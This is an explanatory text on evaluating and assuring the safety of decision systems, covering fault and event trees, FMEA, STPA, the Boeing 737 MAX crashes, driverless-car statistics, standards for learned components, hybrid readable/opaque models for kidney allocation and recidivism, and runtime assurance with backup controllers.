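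A plan can also outperform doctors on average but not in the cases where they most need help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a different sepsis model on 6,928 patients. Its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions overall, but this advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

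The team then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each. Without advice, the physicians chose a treatment that experts rated as optimal 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, the figure was 56.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the recommendation would have produced optimal choices only 31.8% of the time. Physicians often responded to poor advice by choosing a nearby, better dose, so the model's accuracy alone did not predict their decisions well. The cases were written descriptions, and the experiment did not measure patients' survival.

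Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, concludes that most research in this field still develops plans on old records, and that a high score on those records does not show that a plan will improve care. A hospital could use a learned plan to suggest which regimes to test in a trial. *Precision medicine in sepsis* recommends testing any AI treatment recommendation in randomised comparisons.

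### Event trees

Order matters in accidents too, because safety equipment often acts in sequence. An event tree starts with an initiating event and branches according to whether each barrier works. Suppose a chemical tank begins to overfill once every ten years on average. An automatic valve fails to stop the flow 1% of the time. If the valve fails, a basin around the tank fails to contain the spill 5% of the time.

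| What happens | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The valve stops the flow | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| The valve fails, but the basin contains the spill | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.95 | 0.00095 |
| Both barriers fail | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 | 0.00005 |

The last branch is the accident, which is expected about once every 20,000 years. The 5% must be the basin's failure rate when the valve has already failed. That rate may be higher than the basin's usual failure rate if the two barriers share a weakness.

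A company with 100 such tanks would expect only 0.1 accidents in 20 years, so a predictor fitted to past accidents would have almost nothing to learn from. But the company would also expect about 200 overfills and two valve failures in that time, and it can count the overfills and test the valves and basins separately. The tree also shows that halving either the valve's failure rate or the number of overfills would halve the accident rate, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper.

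### State machines and temporal rules

Sometimes an organisation already knows the right order and needs to prevent people or software from skipping a step. A state machine lists the states a process can be in and the steps permitted in each. For example, a hospital could use this one for a blood transfusion:

| Current state | Permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | The laboratory matches a bag to the patient | Matched |
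| Matched | Two nurses check the bag at the bedside | Checked |
| Checked | A nurse starts the transfusion | Running |
| Running | A nurse stops the transfusion | Finished |

If the process is still in the "Matched" state, the software will not start the pump, no matter how urgent a risk score makes the case look. If a nurse changes the bag after the check, the process must return to "Ordered", because the earlier match and check applied to a different bag.

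A temporal rule states the required order directly, without listing every state. In temporal logic, a notation for properties that unfold over time, the rule for each bag is:

(not start) W check

W stands for "weak until", which here means that the transfusion must not start until the check has happened, and must never start if the check never happens. Engineers can formally verify that the state machine obeys this rule, but not that the nurses looked at the bag before they recorded the check.

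Some rules also need a time limit. If a hospital requires a blood culture before antibiotics, a patient whose blood is hard to draw could wait dangerously long for treatment. The hospital might therefore let staff give antibiotics without a culture once 45 minutes have passed since a doctor first suspected sepsis. The transfusion process needs an exception too, because a patient who is bleeding heavily may die before the laboratory finishes matching. An emergency path could let a doctor release unmatched group O blood and record the reason.

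## Finding out how the system can fail

The event tree for the chemical tank worked because engineers already knew that the valve and the basin could fail. The buyer of a new system may not have a list of the ways it can fail, and a high average accuracy can't replace that list.

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose two programs each check 10,000 pictures of a railway line for people on the track. The first makes 100 mistakes, all of them false alarms that stop a train. The second makes only ten, but each time it misses a person. The second program is more accurate, at 99.9% against 99%, but far more dangerous.

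Railway engineers limit the number of dangerous failures per hour. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the strictest level, at which a function must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. AI developers, by contrast, typically aim for an accuracy of 80–99%. A program that checks one picture a second with 99% accuracy makes 36 mistakes an hour. Most may be harmless because the next picture corrects them, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how many are dangerous.

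### Failure mode and effects analysis

A hypothetical incubator for newborn babies uses two temperature sensors on the baby's skin. A controller turns the heater on below 36.5°C and off when either sensor reaches 37.5°C. The main danger is that the baby overheats.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers write down how each part of a system can fail, what would happen if it did and how anyone would notice.

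| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Sign of the failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin sensor | Reads too low | Only the other sensor can stop the heater | The two readings differ | Alarm if they differ by more than 0.5°C |
| Heater switch | Jams on | The baby overheats | Both readings pass 37.5°C | A second switch that also cuts the power |
| Alarm speaker | Makes no sound | Nurses miss other faults | None until an alarm is due | Daily self-test |

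Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores. The product can rank a minor failure above a deadly one. A jammed heater switch might score 10 × 1 × 2 = 20 and a flickering display 3 × 6 × 4 = 72, although only the switch can kill a baby. The team should therefore review every severe failure, whatever its combined score.

FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss dangerous combinations, such as both sensors reading too low.

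### Fault trees and common causes

A fault tree works backwards from the accident to its causes, whereas an event tree works forwards from a first fault. In the incubator, the heater stays on too long if its switch jams *or* if sensor 1 *and* sensor 2 both read too low. Engineers add the probabilities at an "or" if the events are rare, and multiply them at an "and" if the failures are independent.

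Suppose each sensor has a 0.001 chance of reading too low during a baby's stay. If the failures are independent, the chance that both read too low is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million stays.

But one workshop may have calibrated both sensors wrongly. This would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several parts. Suppose 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both:

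- **Common cause:** 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005
- **Separate failures:** (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009
- **Total:** about 0.00005, or one in 20,000 stays

The risk is about fifty times higher than it would be if the sensors failed independently. A third sensor of the same type would hardly reduce it, because the bad calibration would probably affect that one too. A different type of sensor from another workshop would help more. If it cut the shared portion of failures from 5% to 1%, the total risk would fall to about 0.000011.

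Engineers rarely know the shared portion precisely because they see few double failures. They can repeat the calculation with several values and check whether the design is still acceptable at the highest plausible value.

### System-theoretic process analysis

An accident can also happen when every part works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looks for unsafe control as well as broken parts. It has four steps:

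1. Name the losses and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a baby's temperature rising above 38°C.
2. Draw who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive.
3. Ask when each control action would be unsafe: if it is missing, present at the wrong moment, too early or late, or too long or short.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Turning on the incubator's heater is unsafe if the baby is already warm. The controller could do this if a nurse lifts the baby out for a feed and leaves the sensors hanging in the cool air. The sensors correctly report a low temperature, the controller correctly runs the heater, and the nurse returns the baby to an overheated incubator. The maker could prevent this by having the controller stop heating and sound an alarm when a reading falls faster than a baby can cool.

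STPA does not produce probabilities, and it depends on the people who draw the diagram. If they forget that parents sometimes move the sensors, they may miss the dangers this creates. Engineers can use STPA to find dangerous scenarios and a fault tree to estimate how often the measurable ones will occur.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how a wrong assumption can undermine a hazard analysis. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

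MCAS was conventional software with simple logic. If the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up, and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the tail to lower the nose. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches, it could act again five seconds later. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 final report that the left angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air plane read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

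Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated this failure as "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", and assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the same reading also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude. The pilots were the backup for a faulty sensor, but the alerts it triggered also distracted them, so the backup was not independent of the fault. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

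The final report of the US House transportation committee, from September 2020, describes missed chances to fix the design. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could affect MCAS. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the readings from both sensors, stays off if they differ too much, and acts only once each time the angle gets too high.

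Readable logic made the reliance on one sensor easy to see, but Boeing still had to act on it. A proof that the code matched its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because relying on one sensor was part of the specification.

### What a clean test record proves

A manufacturer might hope to replace some of this analysis with testing. Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

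(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the upper limit is:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that both incubator sensors fail together in fewer than one in 20,000 stays would take about 60,000 stays without a double failure. Showing that one sensor fails in fewer than one in 1,000 trials takes only 3,000 trials without a failure, which is why engineers test parts separately and combine the results in a fault tree. They then have to justify their estimate of how often a common cause makes both sensors fail.

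In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the result for a death rate for human drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

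The test is still useful after a death, but it requires more miles, by the same reasoning about 435 million with one death and about 578 million with two. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for up to ten fatal crashes. It criticises earlier estimates, including RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, for using a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few.

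### Driverless cars in 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is close to the 275 million in RAND's test, but the test also requires a count of deaths, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths and serious injuries. RAND also uses a national average rate, while Waymo recommends comparing its cars with human drivers in the same places.

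| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit is about 7.75 / n instead of 3 / n, which gives 0.03 per million miles. Even that limit is about a seventh of the human rate, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

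The comparison has limits. Waymo leaves a crash out of the first row if it has not obtained a police report that would settle how serious the injuries were. The human benchmark excludes freeways and does not adjust for time of day, and the cities covered get little snow. The human average also includes drunk drivers and people driving old cars.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides independent support. It counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million.

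The averages also don't show differences between types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Both figures include crashes regardless of fault.

A fleet of self-driving cars can also have common-cause failures that human drivers do not. A faulty software update could affect every car on the same day, whereas one drunk driver does not impair the others. Miles driven with the old software are weak evidence about whether the new version has a fault.

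### Why learned models are harder to analyse

Suppose the incubator's maker adds a camera and a neural network that detects from the pictures whether the baby is too hot. Engineers can easily identify the dangerous error, reporting a hot baby as cool, but listing everything that might cause it is much harder.

The international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives several reasons why faults in neural networks are hard to find and fix. Training data take the place of a written specification, so engineers have no list of intended behaviours to check one by one. Fixes can also interfere with each other. For example, if the maker adds training pictures of babies under blankets to correct one error, the network may change how it judges babies without blankets. Testers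 also cannot use the program's structure to choose tests, as they can when ordinary software has a separate branch for each case.

Learned models can also rely on spurious cues, as the pneumonia detector did when it used hospital-specific marks on X-rays. If nurses usually moved overheated babies under a bright lamp before photographing them, the network might learn to recognise the lamp. It would do well on test pictures from the same ward but could fail when a hot baby had no lamp nearby. Engineers can test for this by editing the lamp out of some pictures and seeing whether the answers change, but they may never think to suspect the lamp.

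Testing even the known conditions can take a very large number of tests. Four kinds of lighting, six skin tones, five coverings and four positions make 480 combinations. Showing that the error rate is at most 1% in each would take about 300 error-free tests per combination, or 144,000 in total, and these would still not cover the lamp, which isn't among the listed conditions.

TR 5469 recommends designing the tests around the hazard analysis. The maker checks that the test data cover each dangerous situation and its reasonable variations, with enough diverse examples. The maker also checks that small changes to a picture do not alter the result. These checks don't guarantee that every cause of failure will be found, so the design should also limit the harm from a wrong answer whatever its cause, for example with a separate temperature cut-off.

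### What standards ask of learned components

Aviation software has traditionally relied on traceability. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes DO-178, a standard that requires developers to keep a traceable record of the whole development process. Developers can link each requirement to the code that implements it and to a test, but they can't do this for the individual weights of a neural network.

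The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for different evidence, which it calls "learning assurance" in guidance from March 2024. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works well enough on new data and in all foreseeable conditions. They also define the conditions the model is meant for, called its operational design domain, and check that the data represent those conditions. Where nobody can fully explain how the model works, EASA asks for measures against the remaining risk.

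EASA also limits where developers may use these models. Aviation engineers assign parts of an aircraft's systems a level from A, for the most critical, down to E. EASA will at first accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or lower, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. These limits protect passengers only if engineers rate the severity of a failure correctly. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, which usually leads to level C, where EASA would consider a learned component.

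These aviation rules are still changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed a new version of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that act with little or no human involvement. The consultation closed in August. An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that the draft would let a system with a proven net safety benefit qualify for a level one step lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. EASA also drafted a separate set of detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, and these have been open as a proposal since November 2025.

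The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning, ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives a target publication date of June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that road-vehicle standards separate two kinds of problem. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts both standards to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses ISO/PAS 8800 to turn a hazard analysis into requirements for a module that detects whether a car is inside its permitted area.

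For other industries, TR 5469 sorts AI components into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards, while Class II needs extra methods, such as the hazard-based tests. According to the 2024 report, there were no known adequate methods for Class III. Deep-learning models usually fall into Class II or III. If the maker isolates an AI component so that it cannot affect any safety function, existing standards are enough, whatever its class.

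TR 5469 describes methods but does not impose requirements. A planned successor, TS 22440, will impose them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says that the first part of TS 22440 covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

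A hospital that wants the incubator camera now can still ask the maker to state, for each hazard, the conditions tested, the number of independent cases, the number of failures and the upper limit on the failure rate. For example, if the network missed none of the 60 overheated babies in the test, it could still be missing 5% of overheated babies in general.

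## Combining a learned model with rules, physics or review

If the incubator's maker adds a temperature cut-off that works independently of the camera, the neural network's mistakes alone can no longer overheat a baby. The incubator is then a hybrid of a learned model and a rule. Four kinds of hybrid are common, and each provides different evidence.

| Arrangement | What the opaque part does | Evidence the arrangement supplies |
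|---|---|---|
| Readable rules settle clear cases and defer the rest | Decides the deferred cases, unless a person does | A rule and a measured success rate for each settled case |
| A simple controller takes over near a safety limit | Controls the system the rest of the time | A proof, under stated assumptions, that the system stays within the limit |
| A learned correction adjusts a physical model | Adds a small correction as the model runs | Errors with and without the correction |
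| An opaque model helps designers find a simple one | Nothing after the design stage | The simple model's own test results |

### Settling a case by interval

Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 were never transplanted. A procurement organisation offers each kidney to patients in ranked order, and the kidney deteriorates while one hospital after another refuses it. The organisation can leave the list to try to place the kidney faster, but it then bypasses patients with higher priority. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid system built to advise when leaving the list is justified.

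Let p be the chance that someone in the first 100 places on the list accepts the kidney. If the organisation keeps to the list and nobody accepts early, the kidney may go to waste, which counts as a cost of 1. Bypassing the list needlessly costs b. The expected costs are:

- **Keep to the list:** 1 − p
- **Bypass the list:** b × p

Keeping to the list is at least as good as bypassing it when 1 − p ≤ bp, or equivalently when p ≥ 1 / (1 + b). In the main analysis b is 0.5, so the threshold is 2/3. A kidney with a p of 0.6 should leave the list, because the expected loss is 0.30 from bypassing and 0.40 from keeping to the list. The choice of b is a value judgement. Anyone who thinks a needless bypass is as bad as risking a kidney would set b to 1, which lowers the threshold to 1/2 and keeps more kidneys on the list.

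Nobody knows p exactly, so the hybrid uses an interval. If the interval is 0.70 to 0.80, it is entirely above 2/3 and the hybrid chooses the list. If the interval is 0.60 to 0.72, it includes 2/3, so either action could be right and the hybrid defers.

Each interval comes from counting. A rule picks out a group of similar kidneys, and the researchers check how many kidneys in that group found an early taker, using cases that played no part in writing the rule. If the share is q among n kidneys, the 99% interval is:

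(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 2.576

If 75 of 100 kidneys found an early taker, the interval is about 0.63 to 0.84 and the hybrid defers. If 750 of 1,000 did, the interval is about 0.71 to 0.78 and the hybrid does not defer. The interval describes the group, so even when the hybrid does not defer, about a quarter of these kidneys will not find an early taker.

### Results for 21,574 kidneys

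Pollack and colleagues used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016–2019 and from 2023 to June 2025. They fitted two readable models, a single decision tree and a set of 80 rules that a program extracted from a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). The hybrid of these models acts if both output the same action, or if one outputs an action and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they output opposite actions.

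On the 21,574 test kidneys, the single tree had an accuracy of 0.788, the full random forest 0.801 and XGBoost, an opaque model made of boosted trees, 0.815. Readable rules settled 93.5% of the cases and the hybrid deferred the other 6.5%. With XGBoost deciding the deferred cases, the hybrid's accuracy was 0.802. The results differed greatly by route:

| Route | Kidneys | Accuracy of the readable rules | Accuracy of XGBoost |
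|---|---|---|---|
| Both models settle and agree | 17,121 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Only the tree settles | 1,689 | 0.565 | 0.658 |
| Only the forest's rules settle | 1,371 | 0.606 | 0.653 |
| Deferred | 1,393 | (none) | 0.704 |

Some of the low accuracy is deliberate. A group with a 60% chance of early acceptance leaves the list because a wasted kidney is worse than a needless bypass, so 60% of those decisions count as errors. The average decision cost, which accounts for this difference in severity, was 9.1% higher for the hybrid than for XGBoost alone. About two-thirds of the increase came from kidneys that only one readable model decided. Requiring both readable models to agree would reduce the increase to 3.1%, but the hybrid would then defer 20.6% of kidneys.

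The hybrid also flagged 1,920 (70.1%) of the 2,738 usable-looking kidneys that had gone to waste. This doesn't show that flagging would have saved them, because the study used historical data with no live trial, and the hybrid does not choose which patient should get a flagged kidney. The study also used XGBoost in place of the human reviewer, so it didn't test how well people would handle the deferred cases.

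Readable rules let doctors question past practice as well as copy it. One rule removes a kidney from the list if its general quality score is good but the donor's creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, is very high and the donor did not die from lack of oxygen. An AI agent compared 113 rules with medical literature that it had selected, and suggested keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and reconsidering eight. It included this rule among the eight because studies suggest that such injury does not necessarily shorten a transplanted kidney's life. Clinicians have not yet validated the audit. Even if the audit is right about the medicine, keeping these kidneys on the list helps only if hospitals start accepting them.

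### Hard cases and outdated intervals

Deferred cases tend to be hard for any model or person that receives them. XGBoost's accuracy was 0.704 on the deferred kidneys, compared with 0.853 on those that both readable models settled. If human reviewers got half of the deferred kidneys right, the hybrid's overall accuracy would fall only from 0.802 to about 0.789. A hospital should therefore measure accuracy and cost separately for each route, and test its reviewers on deferred cases rather than typical ones.

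The kidney results also show that a hybrid can assign high confidence to hard cases instead of deferring them. XGBoost did even worse on the kidneys that only one readable model settled.

Intervals also go out of date. Early acceptance fell from 71.8% of kidneys in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. If a group's interval was 0.70 to 0.80 and its true rate then fell by the same 14 points, the interval should now be 0.56 to 0.66. That is entirely below 2/3, but the hybrid would still keep these kidneys on the list without deferring any. The models use the year as an input, but the researchers split donors randomly between the training and test sets. Both sets therefore contain the same years, so the test doesn't measure how the rules would perform in a later one.

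The organisation can detect this by regularly recalculating the intervals from recent cases. It will lack data on kidneys that left the list, because nobody will know whether a patient on the list would have accepted them. It could fill this gap by keeping on the list a small random share of the kidneys near the threshold, where the two actions are about equally good.

### Who gets a readable decision

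A hybrid can give some groups readable decisions less often than others. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce a hybrid that predicts whether Florida defendants will reoffend:

1. No prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend
2. More than five prior crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend
3. One to three prior crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend
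4. Everyone else: ask the random forest

This hybrid never gives a readable decision for a defendant under 24, so the defendant's lawyer can't check the prediction by hand, as a 35-year-old's lawyer often can.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure the problem by calculating the share of each group that the readable part covers and subtracting the lowest share from the highest. If the readable part covers 80% of one group and 50% of another, the gap is 30 percentage points. They trained thousands of hybrids with four methods on data about reoffending, income and employment. Some gaps were close to 100 points. The gaps were usually largest when the readable part covered between 25% and 75% of people. With one method, Black defendants generally got readable decisions less often than other defendants.

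A hybrid with high overall coverage can have a large gap in coverage between groups. If it defers 6.5% of all cases, those could include every case from a group that makes up 5% of the total, so an organisation needs to measure coverage for each group.

The gap is often easy to reduce. When the researchers changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a gap above 5 points in the training data, gaps on new data shrank considerably and accuracy hardly changed. But even with this change, equally accurate hybrids often send the same person to different parts, so whether that person gets a readable decision can depend on which hybrid the organisation picks.

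Fairness also requires more than equal coverage. Defendants covered by the second rule can read exactly why the hybrid predicts they will reoffend, but they may still prefer the forest's prediction.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

In runtime assurance, a learned controller runs a machine until a monitor detects that the machine is about to leave safe limits. A simpler, verified controller then takes over. *GURU* (2026) traces this design, called the Simplex architecture, to work by Sha in 2001. The backup only has to keep the machine safe, so it does not need the learned controller's abilities, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out.

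Suppose a learned program steers a warehouse cart at up to 4 metres a second, and a monitor can hand control to a backup that only brakes. The handover takes a quarter of a second, and braking slows the cart by 2 metres a second every second. At top speed, the cart travels 4 × 0.25 = 1 metre before the brakes engage and 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore hand over control while an obstacle is still at least 5 metres away. Engineers can prove that this distance is enough without analysing the learned program.

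Stronger brakes would let the learned program drive closer to obstacles. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the learned controller's freedom is limited by the region in which engineers can certify the backup.

In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers this arrangement as an alternative to fully assuring a complex function at the design stage. The monitor, switch and backup must still meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. A human may serve as the backup. NASA, whose work led to the standard's first version in 2017, describes the arrangement as a "deterministic safety net" around a complex or untrusted system.

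In the best-established example, software supervises human pilots. It automatically pulls an F-16 fighter jet up when the jet is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has lost consciousness. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the software with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots.

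Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their system blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force, and the system completed all 14 tests. The flights are good evidence about the safety system, but they didn't test it with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports that a related system kept a neural network within its limits, but only in simulation.

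### How the switch can fail

A proof about the switch depends on a model of the machine. If a wet floor halves the cart's braking, the cart needs 9 metres to stop instead of 5, and it will hit the obstacle even though the switch works as designed. In the F-16 tests, the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft's response to commands was more complicated than in the simplified model. Engineers can look for such errors by testing the backup in the worst conditions they expect, and can allow for them by adding a margin to the handover point.

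Control can also pass back and forth too often. When the F-16's pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as the balance of control shifted between the pilot and the backup. This would be visible in a log of every intervention, as would unnecessary or late takeovers.

A good learned controller may rarely approach a limit, so ordinary operation is a poor test of the switch. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) therefore plans flights with a scripted controller as well as the neural network, while a safety pilot stands ready to take over. Engineers can script the controller to fly straight toward the limit as often as they want. Jäger and colleagues instead injected faults and found that their system stayed safe.

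Common-cause failures are also a risk. If the cart's program and its monitor share a camera, dirt on the lens can make both fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that copies of a learned component can share design faults, and recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors. Engineers can check for such failures by listing everything the two controllers share, such as sensors, power and software, and disabling each item in turn.

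### A learned correction inside a weather model

A physics-based weather model makes small errors at every step, and a neural network can learn to correct them:

next state = physical model(current state) + learned correction(current state)

In *Batched NN 4D-Var*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) combined a neural network's correction with ECMWF's physics-based model, run at a lower resolution than in operational forecasts. They first trained the network on records of how new observations had changed the model's estimates of the atmosphere. On forecasts for 2025, which they had kept out of training, the correction reduced errors by up to about 4%. The gain peaked after one or two days and then faded.

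The team then continued training the networks on observations from 2024, in date order. During that year, one version cut some errors by more than 10%, although its training used observations from after each forecast began. The networks' 2025 forecasts got worse as this training continued. The team then shuffled the 2024 data and averaged the updates from eight two-day periods at a time. With this method, the 2025 forecasts improved as training continued.

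The learned part fitted one year too closely despite the physical equations, and only a test on another year revealed the problem. Such tests are easy with this kind of hybrid because forecasters can run the physical model with and without the correction and compare errors by region, season and type of weather, including extremes. In this case the correction made forecasts worse in the tropics, so the team switched it off between 30° north and 30° south.

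A correction can also break the laws that the physical model obeys. In the earlier model of a drug drip, for example, if a network adds 1 mg to the amount in the body at each step, the model counts drug that was never given. Engineers can check for this by tracking the total amount, and can limit the size of the correction.

### Using an opaque model to find a simple one

An opaque model can also help at the design stage and then play no part in decisions. For example, it can help the builder of an additive model such as an EBM choose which combinations of inputs to include from the huge number possible.

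In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) use an opaque model to choose which feature interactions to include in an interpretable one. They fit TabPFN, a tabular foundation model, to the data and use a post-hoc explanation method to find which combinations of inputs affect its predictions. They give the few combinations that come up most often to an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns their effects from the real outcomes. If the explanation is wrong, the EBM gets a useless term, but nobody receives a false reason for a decision.

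Tests of the method covered 79 datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 inputs. Among nine ways of choosing combinations of inputs, it had an average rank of 3.05 for predicting categories (lower is better), compared with 3.81 for the standard method used by the explainable boosting machine (EBM). On one collection of datasets with numerical outcomes, the improved EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost and behind TabPFN. Ranks do not measure the size of the differences, and the datasets are much smaller than a large hospital's or bank's.

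The combinations are less certain than the predictions. When the researchers used 100 samples instead of 500 to choose eight combinations, only 60% of the choices stayed the same. Builders should treat each combination as a suggestion for experts to review. The method can also suggest combinations of three inputs, which are harder to read than pairs.

Other forms of this approach, known as distillation, train the simple model to copy the opaque model's predictions. The copy can reproduce the original's mistakes, such as treating asthma as protective for pneumonia patients. Comparing the two models' predictions would not reveal such a mistake, so the copy needs its own test on real outcomes and the same expert review as any other readable model.

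### When one part lends false assurance to the whole

People may trust a whole hybrid system because they can read or verify one part of it. A court might publish three rules for predicting reoffending and call its system transparent, while a random forest makes the predictions for every defendant under 24. An aircraft maker might advertise a safety monitor that is proven to enforce an altitude limit but has no information about other aircraft.

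A buyer can expose this by listing the hazards and asking which part would protect against each one if the learned part gave the worst possible output. If the incubator's network reports every baby as cool, the separate cut-off should still stop the heater. If the court's forest is wrong about everyone it handles, none of the three rules protects a 20-year-old.

By the same test, the kidney hybrid's accuracy on the test kidneys would still be about 0.76 if every deferred decision were wrong. The readable rules can't guarantee a higher accuracy on those data because they guarantee nothing about the deferred kidneys.

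## Introducing a system through staged experiments

Researchers have tested the kidney hybrid only on old records, so nobody knows whether its advice would save any kidneys. An experiment can measure the effect of using a system. Researchers use it in some cases but not in similar ones, and compare the outcomes.

Raji and colleagues use Z for the organisation's policy, which can be 1 when it uses the system and 0 when it does not. If chance decides Z, the average effect of using the system on an outcome Y is:

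E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]

The difference in outcomes between groups with and without the system reflects everything that happens between the score and the outcome, including nurses ignoring alerts. Evaluators can calculate it without knowing how the model works, so an experiment can test an opaque predictor as well as a readable one.

### Five stages

An untested system can hurt people, so a careful organisation exposes only a few people to it at first. A hospital with a new sepsis alert might use these stages and write down its tests before starting. The figures are illustrative.

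| Stage | Who the alert affects | Test that ends the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody, because the software only stores its scores | It catches 60% of cases here, with at most six false alarms for each |
| Supervised pilot | Patients on one ward, where a senior doctor checks every response | Alerts arrive before treatment, and the doctor finds no dangerous pattern |
| Randomised comparison | Half of the patients in the trial | Fewer patients die than under usual care |
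| Gradual expansion | More wards every month | Harm stays below a set limit at each step |
| Monitoring | Every patient | None; a bad result sends the alert back to an earlier stage |

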